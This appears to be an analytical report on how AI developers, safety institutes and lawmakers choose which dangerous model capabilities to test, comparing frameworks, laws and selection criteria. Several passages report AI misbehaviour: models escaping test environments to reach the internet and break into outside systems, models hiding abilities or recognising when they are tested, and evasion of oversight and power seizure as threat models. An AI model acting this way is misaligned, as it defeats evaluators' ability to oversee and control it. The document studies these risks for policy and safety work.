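With a widely available AI model, the model usually has the capability to do harm and the user has the intent. A developer with millions of users can safely assume that some of them want to do serious harm. Before release, it can measure and change the model's capability but not its users' intent. The case for focusing on capability is therefore stronger for AI developers than for armies, which face a few governments whose intentions they can study for years.

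Evaluating a model is therefore more like judging an opponent than building a force, because the evaluator measures an ability that somebody else may use. Davis's approach is closer to proposals for governments. *Radical Optionality*, for example, argues for building institutions that can respond to a broad range of AI scenarios, and a 2026 pilot applied capabilities-based planning to AI crises. Evaluators can still borrow his way of deriving a short list from many imagined cases.

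The analogy with force planning does not extend to control over how a capability is used. A defence ministry decides when to use its own aircraft, so it generally benefits when they are useful in more situations. An evaluator who discovers that a model can break into networks does not decide who will use that ability or why, so the ability's versatility adds to the danger. The developer can restrict access, but it gives up most of that control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

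The model may also be the actor. It then has both the capability and something like intent, as an enemy army does, so evaluators also need to know its propensities. *The Intent Problem in AI Threat Assessment* (2026) argues that a model's dispositions vary so much with context, and are so open to deception, that assessors should rely entirely on capability. That goes too far, because OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra found that the more capable model misbehaved less, which no capability score could have shown. Kehm similarly wanted estimates of enemies to cover both capabilities and intentions, provided that analysts tested the evidence about intentions rigorously and labelled it clearly.

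Evaluators should also avoid inferring a model's propensities from its capabilities. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 documents on how American officials judged the Soviet Union and British officials judged Nazi Germany. The evidence fitted her theory that intelligence agencies infer an adversary's intentions largely from its weapons, because they specialise in counting weapons. A team that specialises in hacking tests could make the same mistake by treating a high score as a sign that a model is inclined to attack.

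### Scenarios return by the back door

Evaluators turned to capabilities to avoid predicting misuses, but their lists of capabilities include misuses. For example, "weapons acquisition", one of the nine entries on the 2023 list, describes something a person might do with a model. It requires abilities such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed, which a vaccine researcher also needs. Evaluators cannot simply list abilities instead, because they call a capability dangerous based on a harm it could lead to, and they need at least a rough scenario to connect the capability to the harm.

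Smith met the same problem in intelligence work. Any important country can do far more than an analyst can fit into a report, so his colleagues left out actions that were unimportant or improbable. For example, they did not warn that Britain could conquer Iceland, because they knew of no British objective this would serve. This was sensible, but it required a judgement about British intentions. Smith warned that such judgements could be wrong, noting that few people had thought Tito, Yugoslavia's communist leader, capable of turning against Stalin. Kehm added that capabilities considered in isolation are limitless and have no practical meaning.

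*A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities*, a short and openly preliminary online post, proposes that analysts start with a combination of mental abilities and ask what harms it might enable. According to the post, this should reduce confirmation bias, because analysts would not begin with a harm and look for ways to justify their beliefs about it. That may be right, but the procedure still needs a catalogue of risks at the outset. It also produces too many cases to examine, since 15 abilities can be combined in 32,767 ways, and 50 in more than a thousand trillion. Analysts have to pick some of them, and the post suggests starting partly with the risks that would have the greatest impact.

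Defenders of capability testing have a better reply, which is to use scenarios without treating them as forecasts. Unlike a forecast, a scenario can be useful even if nothing like it ever happens, because evaluators can treat it as a sample from the range of possible harms and ask what an attacker would need in it. Suppose a team imagines an attack on a hospital, the theft of a weapon design and the failure of a water supply, and finds that all three require an unknown software flaw. Even if none of these events ever happens, the team has found a good reason to test whether models can find such flaws, and the test will be relevant if somebody attacks a bank instead. Davis's planners used their lists of wars in much the same way.

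This reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but it depends on the quality of the sample. Evaluators think of attacks that resemble past ones or fall within their own expertise, rather than drawing scenarios at random. If a team of hackers writes 12 scenarios and 10 involve software flaws, the proportion reflects the team's expertise more than the likely mix of future attacks. A more varied team would help, but its members would still tend to imagine what humans can do, and a model may have abilities that no human has.

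### Finding the route before the attacker does

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that misuse testing works only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding and exploiting routes to harm. If these more skilled evaluators cannot use the model to cause harm, attackers presumably can't either, but the evaluators' failure offers little reassurance if an attacker knows a route they missed.

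Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could meet this condition in principle but do not meet it now. They cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of flaw in which a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold. A project named Naptime then gave the same model better tools and a better workflow, and the model exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. An attacker who had thought of those tools before the evaluators did would have had a far more dangerous model than the evaluators reported.

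Evaluators do have some advantages over people who might misuse a model. They can test a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and they can train it further on dangerous tasks. These advantages disappear if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to outdo amateurs but perhaps not governments, whose specialists are well funded and whose best methods are secret. They add that a government may not try to draw out a model's full capabilities unless the model offers something new or makes an attack much cheaper.

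Evaluators must find every route to harm only if they want to conclude that a model is safe, which seems to require predicting misuses again. One success can be enough to show that a model needs stronger safeguards. Testing capabilities that many misuses share also makes it easier to keep up with attackers. To test vulnerability discovery properly, evaluators must draw out as much of the model's ability to find flaws as an attacker would, but they do not have to guess whether the attacker wants money or secrets.

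The objection still applies fully to harms that use none of the capabilities on the evaluators' list. For example, Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model that had also learned from genetic data might notice biological threats that humans had missed. The objection is even stronger when the model itself is the actor. Human attackers can use only the abilities they manage to bring out, but a misaligned model might use abilities that nobody had brought out, or hide them during a test. Evaluators can try to train a model to stop hiding an ability when they have examples of good performance, such as attacks on known software flaws, but they have no such examples for a kind of attack that humans have never discovered.

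### Harm depends on more than the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Its main example is phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The message may be an ordinary email about an urgent deadline, and the model that writes it never receives the harmful attachment. A model could avoid helping with phishing only by refusing to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences outside the model, such as software that scans incoming mail.

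They made a similar point about biological weapons, writing that the information is already on the internet and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. This is a good objection to tests that only ask a model to recite facts, but a weaker one to evaluations in which novices attempt practical laboratory work with a model's help, because those test one of the hard parts.

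*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replied that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or setting, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The original essay partly allows for this, since it accepts that models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. The practical disagreement is about how many dangerous capabilities resemble email writing, where testing and restricting models achieves little, and how many are rare enough for such tests and restrictions to matter.

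Smith's article distinguished a country's gross capability, what it could do if nobody opposed it, from its net capability, what it could achieve against opposition. If two rivals grow stronger at the same rate, their gross capabilities increase but their net capabilities stay the same. Most model evaluations, including Zero Energy, which has no human defenders, measure something close to gross capability. The harm that follows a model's release depends on net capability, and defenders can use the model too.

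Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, asked policymakers to consider the balance between attackers and defenders in each field, instead of offensive capabilities alone. They developed the point in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it breaks, have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone can download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. So a model's ability to find flaws does not establish that releasing it would do more harm than good.

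The history of fuzzers is an encouraging but imperfect guide. A fuzzer typically finds a way to make a program fail, and a skilled person must then work out how to turn the failure into an attack, whereas Mythos did both. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves do not expect a smooth transition, and consider schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. Finding flaws helps defenders only if somebody repairs them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, reports that an industry veteran thinks repair is the real problem.

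### Tying safeguards to a dual-use capability

A developer can set a capability threshold without first working out who might attack whom. If the results are worrying, Shevlane and colleagues suggest responses such as pausing the training run, training a smaller model or limiting release. But a safeguard that blocks attackers can also block defenders. Saxe's *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* argues that whoever decides on a release has to judge which side will benefit more from each form of release.

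Anthropic tried to favour defenders by giving only a few major technology companies access to Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing (IAPS, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*). These companies maintain much of the software that others rely on, so they could use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Developers can therefore still link safeguards to test results when a capability is dual-use, though dual use is a reason to choose those safeguards carefully. Narayanan and Kapoor call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, because under-defended organisations also need help and openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones.

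Kapoor and Narayanan also want capability tests to continue, but for a different purpose. They think testers should find out what attackers will soon be able to do and warn the people who run the defences, rather than test whether people can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes. In May 2026, they and their colleagues called for independent evaluators to study AI agents on long, real-world tasks, which benchmarks cannot cover at a reasonable cost.

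Independent testing matters because a developer that must restrict its product whenever a test finds a dangerous capability has a reason not to look hard. The 2024 essay argues that a company that built the most powerful hacking system it could might discover that its model is useful to criminals and that it can't stop them, so it would be better off not knowing. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that outside groups lead such tests, but warn that these groups can also be biased. They noted that, until recently, much of the evidence that language models increase biological risk had come from groups with funding from a small number of effective altruism organisations.

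## Where lists of dangerous capabilities come from and how much of them is tested

Evaluators need a list of capabilities to test. As of late 2026, the most influential lists come from a few AI companies and from lawmakers, who drew partly on the companies' work. Most of these lists name the same few dangers.

### How a company draws up its list

Meta describes the most concrete procedure in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026. Staff hold workshops with experts, some from outside the company, to look for new catastrophic outcomes and new ways of reaching known ones. If they find any, they design tests for them. They start by naming a catastrophe, then identify the threat scenarios that could produce it, and then the capabilities that would make each scenario possible. For some types of risk, Meta has to involve government officials because they have knowledge that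 the company lacks.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a similar method. Google's analysts draw on the company's own catalogues of risks, its staff's expertise and outside research. They identify the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then set each threshold at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of those paths, so a path that nobody has foreseen gets no threshold.

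Incident records also help, but mostly with known dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls past deployments an important source of information on existing risks, but adds that the company may need safeguards against harms that have never happened. OpenAI also takes feedback from academics, industry bodies and the US government and its partners. Officials may know about a weapons programme or hacking group that no company has heard of, but outsiders cannot check what the officials contributed.

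Companies also read each other's lists. In its footnotes, OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for choosing capabilities, and notes that its reporting system parallels Anthropic's. Google cites the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. METR, the non-profit that grew out of ARC Evals, proposed this type of policy in 2023. It has since drafted a sample for other developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by an imaginary AI company.

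Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, observed that nearly all the published capability thresholds came from company policies, and that the companies had not explained how they chose them. He did not blame them, because thorough research might have taken years while models kept improving. But without an explanation, outsiders could not tell whether a company had studied a capability and left it out or had never considered it.

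Since 2024, the companies have explained a little more about their rules for choosing capabilities, but they have still published little of the analysis that led from those rules to a particular list. OpenAI published five criteria that a capability must meet before the company tracks it closely. Anthropic now promises regular risk reports that state how it decides which threats to assess. Google says that it chose its domains "based on early research", but its framework doesn't set out that research.

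### The lists in late 2026

OpenAI has two lists of dangerous capabilities. The Preparedness Framework covers the harms the company itself considers most severe, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations and sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. This financial threshold is at least 100 times lower than the first. The second list is also broader, since it includes manipulation and covers losing control of a model more fully.

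The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. The first covers helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical and biological weapons, and the second covers replacing the rare experts needed to develop new types. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. The fourth covers automated research.

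Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, even though the company restricted Claude Mythos largely because of its hacking ability. In a separate proposal for regulation, Anthropic names offensive cyber operations as one of four risks that lawmakers should prioritise. The company says it addresses some concerns, including legal requirements that go beyond the policy, in other documents. A capability's absence from a company's main list is therefore weak evidence that the company ignores it.

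Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025. The laboratory's accompanying tests covered seven areas, including collusion between AI systems, which the American companies rarely treat as a separate category. Britain's AISI has no product to release, so its list is a research programme instead of a set of release conditions. Its 2025 research agenda includes criminal misuse and human influence alongside the more familiar dangers.

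| List | Weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research | Manipulation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological under study | Yes | Yes | No | Related abilities under study |
| OpenAI, legal framework | All four types | Yes | Within loss of control | Exploratory | Yes, mostly exploratory |
| Anthropic | Biological and chemical | No threshold | Yes | No | Sabotage by misaligned systems |
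| Google | All four types | Yes | Yes | Exploratory | Stealth and situational awareness |
| Meta | Biological and chemical | Yes | No separate domain | No | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Biological and chemical | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deception, self-replication, collusion |
| AISI | Biological and chemical | Yes | Within autonomous systems | Yes | Yes |

The same word in two rows can refer to different commitments. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches its "High" threshold for biology. When a model reaches Google's level for stealth and situational awareness, Google periodically assesses the risk and adds further safeguards only if it judges the risk unacceptable. For categories "under study", OpenAI commits to developing threat models and better measurements.

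### What the law fixes

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a developer can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most powerful models must always consider four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Developers must also look for other risks. They start from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Within these, they list the risks that their model could pose, using general research, what they know about the model and similar ones, and information from the EU's AI Office. They then examine the nature and source of each risk and decide which ones are systemic, meaning roughly that they arise from the most advanced models and could do damage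 on a large scale. This procedure can cover a danger that the drafters did not think of, but only if the developer decides to add it.

Signatories then have to evaluate their models for each risk they have identified and define tiers of severity. According to the rule quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The last condition prevents a company from running out of tiers to test for as its model improves.

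Tests are more developed for some of the four specified risks than for others. OpenAI's legal framework describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, which the company thinks it can often address better by monitoring use after release.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight. The last of these counts only if the act is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

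These details affect what the definition covers. A ruinous cyberattack might fall outside it if a criminal directed the model through every step, because a human was overseeing the model. The list omits manipulation and automated AI research, though a developer might argue that the latter could lead to a loss of control.

SB 53 lets large developers choose their own capability tests. According to the text that METR quotes, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and must comply with it. A developer can therefore break the law by failing to run tests it promised, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less and to word its commitments vaguely.

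New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a different standard of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers then amended it to follow California's approach closely, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too makes large developers publish safety frameworks but leaves most of the choice of tests to them. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. It is also the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

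### Why the lists agree

By a rough count, 11 of the 12 company policies that METR compared in December 2025 covered biological or chemical weapons, and 11 covered cyberattacks or malware. Six covered automated AI research, and two covered manipulation. Several companies have since revised their policies.

One explanation is that the companies looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusion. This fits cyberattacks best, because anyone writing a new list in autumn 2026 would have included them. Cyprus Mail's *Meta AI model hacks company during cybersecurity test* (2026) recounts that an OpenAI model used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet during a security test that summer. Models from Anthropic and Meta broke into outside systems after misconfigured tests gave them internet access. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*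 (2026) said the company could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had critical cyber capabilities.

But companies had started listing cyberattacks in 2023, when models were far weaker, so the recent incidents justify the entry without explaining why companies first added it. The case for the other two common entries rests more on argument. OpenAI reasons that a new pathogen could kill millions of people and that society would have few defences against it. Anthropic reasons that a model able to speed up AI research could bring on all the other dangers sooner. These are good arguments, and several companies could have arrived at them independently.

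The other explanation is copying, and the footnotes show that at least some took place. Karnofsky found in 2024 that all the major efforts he knew of used the same or similar four domains: chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, persuasion, and autonomy. The lists then passed into law. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI later wrote its legal framework to satisfy the Californian and European rules. The company's list and the law have influenced each other, so they are not independent sources.

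Copying does not fully explain the lists, because the companies have changed them in different directions. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive and spread without human help. In 2024 the company decided that the level it had chosen did not call for stronger safeguards, and made it a checkpoint that would prompt more testing instead. Its current policy has no separate threshold for autonomous replication. OpenAI keeps autonomous replication among the capabilities it is still studying. Meta added its first section on loss of control in April 2026.

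Companies may also agree because they prefer dangers they can measure. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it can build a test whose results reflect the potential harm. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields where very fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now, its evaluations for that threshold cover only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. An AI company already has expert programmers, computers and records of its own research, but it would need a great deal of outside help to study weapons development.

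The most likely history combines all of these. A small group of people working on AI safety chose the original entries based on plausible arguments. Other companies borrowed the entries they found convincing and could test, and later evidence greatly strengthened the case for one of them. Eleven policies that cover biological or chemical weapons are therefore not eleven independent findings. The Shanghai list offers some reassurance because it comes from a different country, but it was written with knowledge of the Western frameworks. The agreement is a reason to keep testing the common entries, but it is weak evidence that they are the only ones worth testing.

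### How much of the lists gets tested

*Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study by Matteo Prandi and colleagues, collected 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks. The researchers had a language model judge which of the capabilities and propensities named in the EU's rules each question tested, and they checked its judgements. More than half of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact. None tested the ability to evade human oversight, to self-replicate or to develop AI autonomously.

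These zeros come from public benchmarks, which mostly measure whether a model is useful and accurate. Their designers never intended them to cover catastrophes such as loss of control. Developers and institutes build separate tests for those, many of them private. AISI, for example, has a set of tasks for the skills involved in self-replication, and Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models for all seven of its areas in 2025. Still, the study shows that a regulator could learn almost nothing about loss of control from the benchmark scores companies usually advertise.

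The companies' own safety reports cover much more. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate assessments of weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. It has about 12 pages on weapons, 7 on cyberattacks and 15 on manipulation. OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring to address manipulation, so whether anyone tests a model's ability to manipulate people before its release depends heavily on which company made it. Google's report also has a section on independent external testing for each of the three types of misuse, but none for loss of control.

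A long report can still leave outsiders unable to judge the results. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the length of Google's 217-page report but found it frustrating. He often couldn't tell what a score meant, and he thought Google had been selective in its comparisons with earlier models. He also noted that the new model was much more likely than its predecessors to recognise when it was being tested, which makes a low score harder to trust. This is one reader's opinion, but he reads these reports closely, and scores he can't interpret do little to help the public check a company's conclusions.

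Coverage also depends on how hard the tests are. When Karnofsky reviewed the company policies in 2024, a typical biology evaluation tested whether a model could answer questions about chemical and biological weapons. A model could answer them and still be far from able to guide an amateur through making such a weapon. Failing an easy test was reassuring, but once models began to pass, the results no longer showed whether they were dangerous. Karnofsky proposed pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For biology, a model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as producing a weapon. He argued that if the model succeeded, the company should assume a strong possibility that it had the dangerous capability, because no harder test would be available.

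The companies assess automated AI research partly by observing their own work instead of running tests. Google argues that outsiders may put more effort into misusing a model than its evaluators do, but are unlikely to put more effort into AI research than Google does. It can therefore check whether its own research has sped up. The Argon report found no significant speedup of the whole research process, although AI had automated parts of it.

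Anthropic uses similar evidence. A model crosses the company's threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses if AI progress doubles from its previous rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a constant overall rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that such a trend might continue unchanged, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement.

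Observing real research avoids the problem of artificial test tasks. But an acceleration becomes visible only after it has begun, and outsiders have no access to most of the records. Even insiders find the judgement difficult. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

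### Listed but hardly tested

Several lists include nuclear and radiological weapons, usually under the abbreviation CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, because much of the essential information is secret. It also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. Those barriers are a reason to worry less about nuclear weapons than about biological ones, but they are not evidence from testing models. Anthropic's earlier thresholds covered all four kinds of weapon, while its current ones mention only chemical and biological weapons.

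Chemical weapons are on every list of dangerous capabilities, but they get less attention than that suggests. OpenAI prioritizes biological evaluations because a biological attack could do more damage, and it uses the results as an indicator of both biological and chemical risk. This saves time, and the two kinds of work share some skills, such as following a laboratory procedure. But if a model were better at chemistry than at biology, its biology score would understate the chemical danger, and nobody would find out without testing chemistry separately.

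### Proposed but seldom listed

"Political strategy", one of the nine capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues named in 2023, has largely disappeared from the company lists. The closest current concern is that someone could use AI to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who might refuse. If AI systems could do those people's jobs, a small group could seize power without their cooperation. The group might be a government's leaders, or executives at an AI company with access to better models than anyone else.

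The danger of someone using a model to seize power would be hard to turn into a single test, because they would need planning, persuasion, hacking and perhaps control of weapons, and the model might be merely good at each. The danger also depends on who has access to the model and whether anyone can stop them. The usual remedy of giving powerful models only to trusted users fails if those users are the threat. Company leaders approve the lists of dangerous capabilities, and they have little reason to add themselves as a danger.

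Anthropic's policy comes closest to including it. Its threshold for automated research mentions rapid disruption of the global balance of power. For models that reach the threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers prevent even insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive, from getting around the rules on use. But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow it alone. The recommendation also applies only once a model is good enough at AI research, and a model might be useful for seizing power well before then.

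## Criteria for deciding which capabilities make the list

Expert workshops, incident records and other companies' lists yield more candidate capabilities than anyone can test closely, so a company has to drop some. The simplest way is to use a filter, a set of criteria that a capability must meet to get on the list. A filter doesn't rank the capabilities that pass.

Two published sets of criteria are explained in enough detail to compare. OpenAI introduced five criteria in April 2025 in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, drawing partly on Meta's framework. Karnofsky proposed five different ones in December 2024, as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He called his proposal a sketch and warned that further analysis might undermine any item on it. He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic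 and OpenAI through his spouse.

### OpenAI's filter

OpenAI tracks a capability closely if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** A plausible threat model ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
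4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome with the tools that existed before frontier AI. OpenAI gives 2021 as an example date.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** Once the outcome occurs, people suffer the severe harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it from following.

Helping a novice make a known pathogen meets all five criteria. The novice could follow the model's advice until the laboratory work succeeds, and evaluators can test how good that advice is. A pandemic could kill far more than thousands of people. Few novices could have made the pathogen in 2021, and nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading.

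The "net new" criterion excludes fewer capabilities than it seems to. OpenAI counts an outcome as new if people could not previously have achieved it at the same scale, with the same kind of actor or at the same cost. Experts could already make known pathogens in 2021, but a novice who can do so is a new kind of actor. An existing crime also counts as new if a model makes it much cheaper to commit. The severity criterion excludes more, because few misuses could plausibly kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

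OpenAI decided that three categories met the criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It measures these for every release the framework covers. In September 2026, it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for self-improvement.

The framework is due for revision. By mid-August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI no longer thought the framework fitted the systems it was building. But the changes in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concern monitoring, security and alignment during training. OpenAI did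 not propose new criteria for choosing capabilities and was still using the same three categories for GPT-6.2 in November.

### Karnofsky's filter

Karnofsky was looking for "tripwires", capabilities that should oblige a developer to have strong protections in place, even if that means delaying a model. He wanted each one to meet these criteria:

1. **A plausible threat model.** If developers released a model with the capability widely and without special protections, it would add to the risks that society already faces.
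2. **A need for challenging protections.** Reducing the risk could take costly measures or long preparation, such as securing a model's weights against thieves with a government's support.
3. **Very high damage potential.** Without such protections, there is a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion, or both.
4. **A usable description.** Evaluators can design the hardest practical tests, his "limit evals", from the description.
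5. **Early arrival.** Models might acquire the capability relatively soon.

OpenAI's filter has no equivalent of the requirement that a risk be hard to protect against. Karnofsky reasons that if a cheap and quick measure would remove a risk, a developer should take it as soon as the risk looks even somewhat plausible, and doesn't need an elaborate commitment made years ahead. Leaving such risks off the list keeps it short, but is safe only if someone takes the measure.

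The two filters also differ on economic damage. Karnofsky cites an estimate that NotPetya, a destructive 2017 cyberattack, caused $10 billion in damage. A substantial chance of something slightly worse would meet his lower figure, while OpenAI's economic bar is far higher. But OpenAI requires only a plausible threat model that reaches its bar, so a very unlikely disaster could pass its severity test and fail Karnofsky's.

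In principle, Karnofsky wants protections to prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the benefits people lose when a developer delays a useful model. Suppose a capability brings a 5% chance of a $200 billion disaster, and protections would cut the chance to 1%. Expected damage would fall from $10 billion to $2 billion, so the protections would be worth having if they cost less than $8 billion. Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for AI. Karnofsky and his collaborators made rough estimates after talking to company staff, government institutes and subject experts, and he acknowledged that none of the underlying threat models had yet led to an in-depth public report.

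To judge which capabilities might arrive soon, he mostly considered things that some humans can already do through a computer, as a remote worker would. He also left out capabilities when another one on the list would give early warning of them. For example, he listed research on AI but not on robotics or surveillance, because developers are especially likely to train models for AI research, which is also easier to test.

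He ended up with six candidates:

- advising a non-expert well enough to make and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- raising the weapons programmes of several moderately resourced states to the level of a top team of experts
- greatly increasing how many people a professional campaign can persuade per dollar
- raising a moderately resourced state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services
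- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws
- automating AI research, or dramatically accelerating it

Karnofsky thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker for the two hacking entries than for some of the others. Models have since become much better at finding and exploiting flaws, as Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra demonstrated. That confirms his guess that these capabilities would arrive early, but it doesn't establish how much damage they will do.

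### Four cases through both filters

Neither OpenAI nor Karnofsky published a scorecard for every candidate, so some of the verdicts below are inferences from their criteria.

| Case | OpenAI | Karnofsky | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud at scale | Would probably fail | Left out | Whether banks and others can respond before losses become severe |
| Political persuasion | Dropped in 2025 | Included | Whether damage to democracy counts as severe harm |
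| Nuclear weapons | Under study | Not listed | Secrecy and physical barriers |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Included | Whether an indirect path to severe harm is enough |

**Fraud at scale.** A model could hold convincing conversations with thousands of potential victims at once. Karnofsky uses fraud as his example of a threat that does not meet his damage-potential criterion. After the first incidents, banks would probably spend more on detecting fraud, partly with the same kind of AI, and so reduce the potential losses before they became overwhelming. Under OpenAI's criteria, cheaper fraud could count as net new, and evaluators could probably test for it. It would be less likely to meet the criteria for severity and for instantaneous or irremediable harm, because the losses would build up over many separate crimes, giving people time to respond. Both sets of criteria therefore leave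 fraud to banks, which is reasonable as long as somebody checks that the banks are keeping up.

Nuclear weapons meet any severity criterion, and in 2023 OpenAI tracked them in a single category with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. In 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its list of capabilities under study. The secrecy of weapons research makes the capability harder to measure, and the physical barriers to building a bomb make it less plausible that a model's advice would be enough to produce one. OpenAI still trains its models not to help with high-risk weapons questions and tests whether they refuse.

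Karnofsky doesn't say why he leaves out nuclear weapons, but his argument about biological and chemical weapons suggests a reason. He worries about those partly because someone with the right expertise could plausibly make some of them on a modest budget, without materials that are particularly hard to get. A nuclear weapon requires material such as uranium, which a model can't supply even if it can replace a missing expert. This argument is strong for a lone terrorist but weaker for a government that already has the material and lacks the experts.

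**AI self-improvement.** Faster AI research could cause harm indirectly. OpenAI argues that a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration could have severe consequences that are difficult to predict, and that the risk is plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports the company's concern that people could lose practical control over how AI develops. Karnofsky similarly argues that very fast progress might quickly produce models with the other dangerous capabilities on his list, or give one company or country a destabilising lead.

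OpenAI defines its thresholds for AI self-improvement relative to research in 2024. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach the Critical threshold is to produce a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months.

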